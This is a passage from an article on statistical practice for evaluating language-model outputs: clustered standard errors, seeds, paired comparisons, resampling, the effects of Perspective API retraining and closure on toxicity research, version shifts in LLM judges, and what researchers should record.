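where p_c is the pass rate for prompt c. Suppose 170 of the 175 texts pass. If the five failures come from five different prompts, the clustered standard error is 1.2 points. If they all come from one prompt, it is 2.8 points, because the score then depends on whether that one prompt was in the test. On three real benchmarks, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.1 to 3.

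The clustered error is the right one for a claim about prompts in general. A re-run uses the same 35 prompts, so only randomness in the generated text can change the result. On this basis, the rise in negative sentiment from 94.3% to 96.6% is about one standard error of the difference, which is unremarkable. The rise in the non-toxic share from 90.7% to 96.9% is about 2.4 standard errors.

Generating more texts per prompt reduces only the part of a score's variance that comes from randomness in the writing. In an example of Miller's, pass rates for different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Going from one text per prompt to four halves the variance of the score, but even an unlimited number of texts would cut it by only two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more prompts.

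### Seeds and temperature

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. With the same seed, software and hardware, a system should normally generate the same texts again. In their 2026 comparison, Lorandi and Belz used the seeds 789, 3443 and 9817 for every system and ran each one with its original library versions.

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. Extra sampling seeds add texts per prompt without adding prompts, so the roughly 43,000 sentiment texts from each system in that study come from only 7,231 prompts. Training seeds are a separate source of variation, and two training runs of the same model may differ more than two samples from a single trained model.

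Some researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token. Miller advises against this unless they are studying the model at temperature zero. In his example of one-word answers, the model's answer to a given prompt then always passes or always fails. The variance is the same as with one random answer per prompt, but sampling more answers per prompt no longer reduces it.

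### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

When two systems write from the same prompts, researchers can subtract one system's pass rate from the other's for each prompt and analyse the differences. A prompt that is hard for both then has little effect on the result. If SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the systems' scores across prompts, the standard error of the lead is

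√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

Suppose two systems are scored on the same test items, and their scores each have a standard error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between them is 2.0 points, or 2.8 if researchers ignore the pairing. A lead of 5 points would be clear with pairing but inconclusive without it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two systems.

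Resampling by prompt gives a margin of error without a formula:

1. Draw 35 prompts at random from the 35 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. For each prompt drawn, take all the texts from both systems.
3. Compute the lead on this new set.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

Drawing single texts instead of whole prompts would treat related texts as independent and make the range too narrow. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore draws whole groups. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons when a study tests many pairs of systems.

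Resampling can't make up for a small set of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampled intervals were also too narrow on small test sets, and that clustered standard errors did not fully fix this when there were few groups. They prefer Bayesian models in such cases.

Another check is to compare two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If the analysis often finds a clear difference between them, its margins of error are too narrow. This problem may be common. The paper cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

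### When Perspective changed

With Perspective, the scorer changed while the texts stayed the same. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, retrained the classifier from time to time, often without notice, and users could not go back to an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by re-scoring old texts. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its published scores date from 2020 or earlier. When the researchers scored the same prompts again in February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%.)

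Many of the score changes were corrections. The opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. One prompt with a strong obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The newer classifier was probably more valid, at least on such cases, but its scores could not be compared with the old ones.

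The change also affected HELM, a public benchmark that adds new language models over time and had been running for only about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored outputs of its 37 models, the toxic share changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved up from 35th to 23rd, although its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. After re-scoring, the models ranked 17th to 34th were within 1.8 points of each other, so a small change in score could move a model many places.

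The most serious errors arise when a paper scores its own method with the current version of a scorer but copies older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity and bias during generation, had a published expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts) of 33.2%. A few months later, the same texts scored 23.6%. A new method that scored 28% in 2023 would therefore look better than UDDIA if compared with the published figure, even though it was worse when both were scored with the current version.

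The UDDIA paper had this problem too, since it took its baseline scores from a 2021 paper. After Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored every method's texts, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than in the published comparison.

Researchers may also use a scorer to decide which prompts count as toxic. Many prompts that the older version of Perspective labelled toxic no longer qualified under the newer one, and these prompts probably led to milder continuations. Researchers who re-scored the continuations but kept the old prompt labels made models look less toxic than if they had used one version for both.

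### What the closure takes away

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check those scores or score a new system in the same way. Known faults, such as higher scores for African-American English, will also be harder to explain, because Jigsaw never fully documented how it collected the labels. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

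To save part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They published the scores with the date and time of each query, because Perspective gives no version number. Their archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and the outputs of several controlled-generation studies. It leaves out the texts, so readers have to get them from the original datasets, some of which may disappear.

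With the archive, a researcher can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from those of the final version of Perspective. This doesn't recover the versions from 2020 or 2022. It also doesn't give a reliable formula for converting one classifier's scores to the other's, because the relation between them may be different for text from a new system.

### Possible replacements

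Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no current classifier combines full version control with a clearly specified idea of toxicity. These are the main candidates:

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Anyone can download it and keep a copy | Learned from Jigsaw's data, rates swearing as toxic whatever the intent, and covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free and needs no set-up | OpenAI may change the model behind the same name |
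| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Downloadable, and users can write their own definition of harmful text | The definition is in a prompt, which also needs a recorded version |

Discourse's *Google Perspective API*, the page for a forum-software plugin, recommends moving to general language models, in particular through Discourse's own AI plugin. That may suit a forum moderator, who needs good decisions today, but a researcher also needs to be able to reproduce them in three years.

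### Frozen or updated

A classifier that anyone can download and keep gives the same text the same score for as long as the software runs. SiEBERT and the other common sentiment classifiers are downloadable. A developer can upload new weights under the same name, so the name alone does not identify which version produced a score. Hosting platforms give each upload a revision hash, a code that identifies the exact files, and the scoring program can request that revision.

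A frozen classifier keeps its mistakes while language changes. Toxicity classifiers need updates to recognise new slurs and coded insults. Words of praise and blame probably change more slowly, but a classifier trained on old film reviews may still handle the style of current language models badly. Developers also have years to find methods that happen to exploit a frozen scorer's errors.

An updated scorer can correct such mistakes, but its scores can't be compared with earlier results unless the old texts still exist and can be rescored. Suppose system A scored 90% in 2024 and system B scores 94% under a new version in 2026. If the new version gives A's stored texts 95%, B is 1 point behind A rather than 4 points ahead.

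When results span several years, it is usually best to keep one frozen classifier, add a newer one, and run both on all the stored texts. If both rank the systems in the same order, the frozen classifier's age hardly matters. If the rankings differ, people should read some of the texts that the two classifiers label differently. Researchers who can keep only one should choose the frozen classifier for repeating an old experiment, and whichever agrees better with human readers for a new claim about quality.

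### Language-model judges on a provider's servers

A hosted judge has the same weakness as Perspective, since its provider can change or remove it. Updating a judge can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, with little improvement in the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive judges on four datasets of judgements. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion one gave a robust improvement, but no step between neighbouring larger Qwen3 models or successive MiniMax releases did.

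Fixing the scorer's version does not remove all variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Some verdicts changed when she repeated the same set-up. When she told the judge to put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged repeats, but the overall score barely moved.

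*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes testing a new judge on a fixed set of texts from the same task before using it. What to do next depends on how the scores have changed. In this invented example, the old judge gave three texts 4, 6 and 8:

| New scores | What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | Every score is 1 lower | Add 1 to the new scores |
| 6, 4, 8 | Two texts have traded places | Re-score all the old outputs |
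| 7, 7, 7 | The judge no longer separates the texts | Don't use the new judge |

If a new scorer ranks texts in a different order, adding a constant to its scores or rescaling them cannot restore the old order. Using an open judge model fixed at one revision avoids much of this problem, though it may be less accurate than the best hosted judge.

### What to record

| Record | Details | A case where it mattered |
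|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Name, exact version and date of scoring; for a judge, also its prompt, settings and raw replies | The Prior CTG paper and script used different toxicity scorers |
| Threshold | The cut-off, and whether a score equal to it passes | The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, but its code doesn't |
| Prompts | The full list, with any labels that divide it into groups | Old prompt labels made models look less toxic |
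| Decoding settings | Temperature, sampling method, length limit, steering strength and library versions | The published settings reveal that DExperts may have run with its steering switched off |
| Seeds | Every seed, the number of texts per prompt, and what each average and margin covers | Lorandi and Belz could not tell what some published standard deviations referred to |
| Outputs | Every text with its score, including discarded ones, before and after any clean-up | Pozzobon and colleagues could re-score HELM because its outputs were public |
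| Control set | A fixed set of texts, with their original scores | A change in Perspective went unnoticed in HELM |

The outputs matter most, because a later researcher can score them again with any tool. Keeping them takes little space.

The control set shows when re-scoring is necessary. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve hosted judges score the same 12 essays at the start, in the middle and at the end of data collection. One, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable during the study, and all 12 scoring requests to it failed. A withdrawal is easy to notice, but detecting a subtle change in behaviour takes a larger set when the scores are simple labels. If an update changes 5% of labels, there is a 54% chance that none of the labels in a set of 12 texts will change, and a 5% chance with 60 texts.

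A good control set would contain a few hundred texts from several systems, including some near the cut-off, where labels are most likely to change. With a hosted judge, researchers should score the set twice on the first day to measure how much the scores vary between runs. They should then score it again before adding any new system. If the scores have changed by more than that variation, they should follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice for benchmarks and re-score every earlier system. If they cannot re-score one, they should mark its score in the table as out of date or leave it out.
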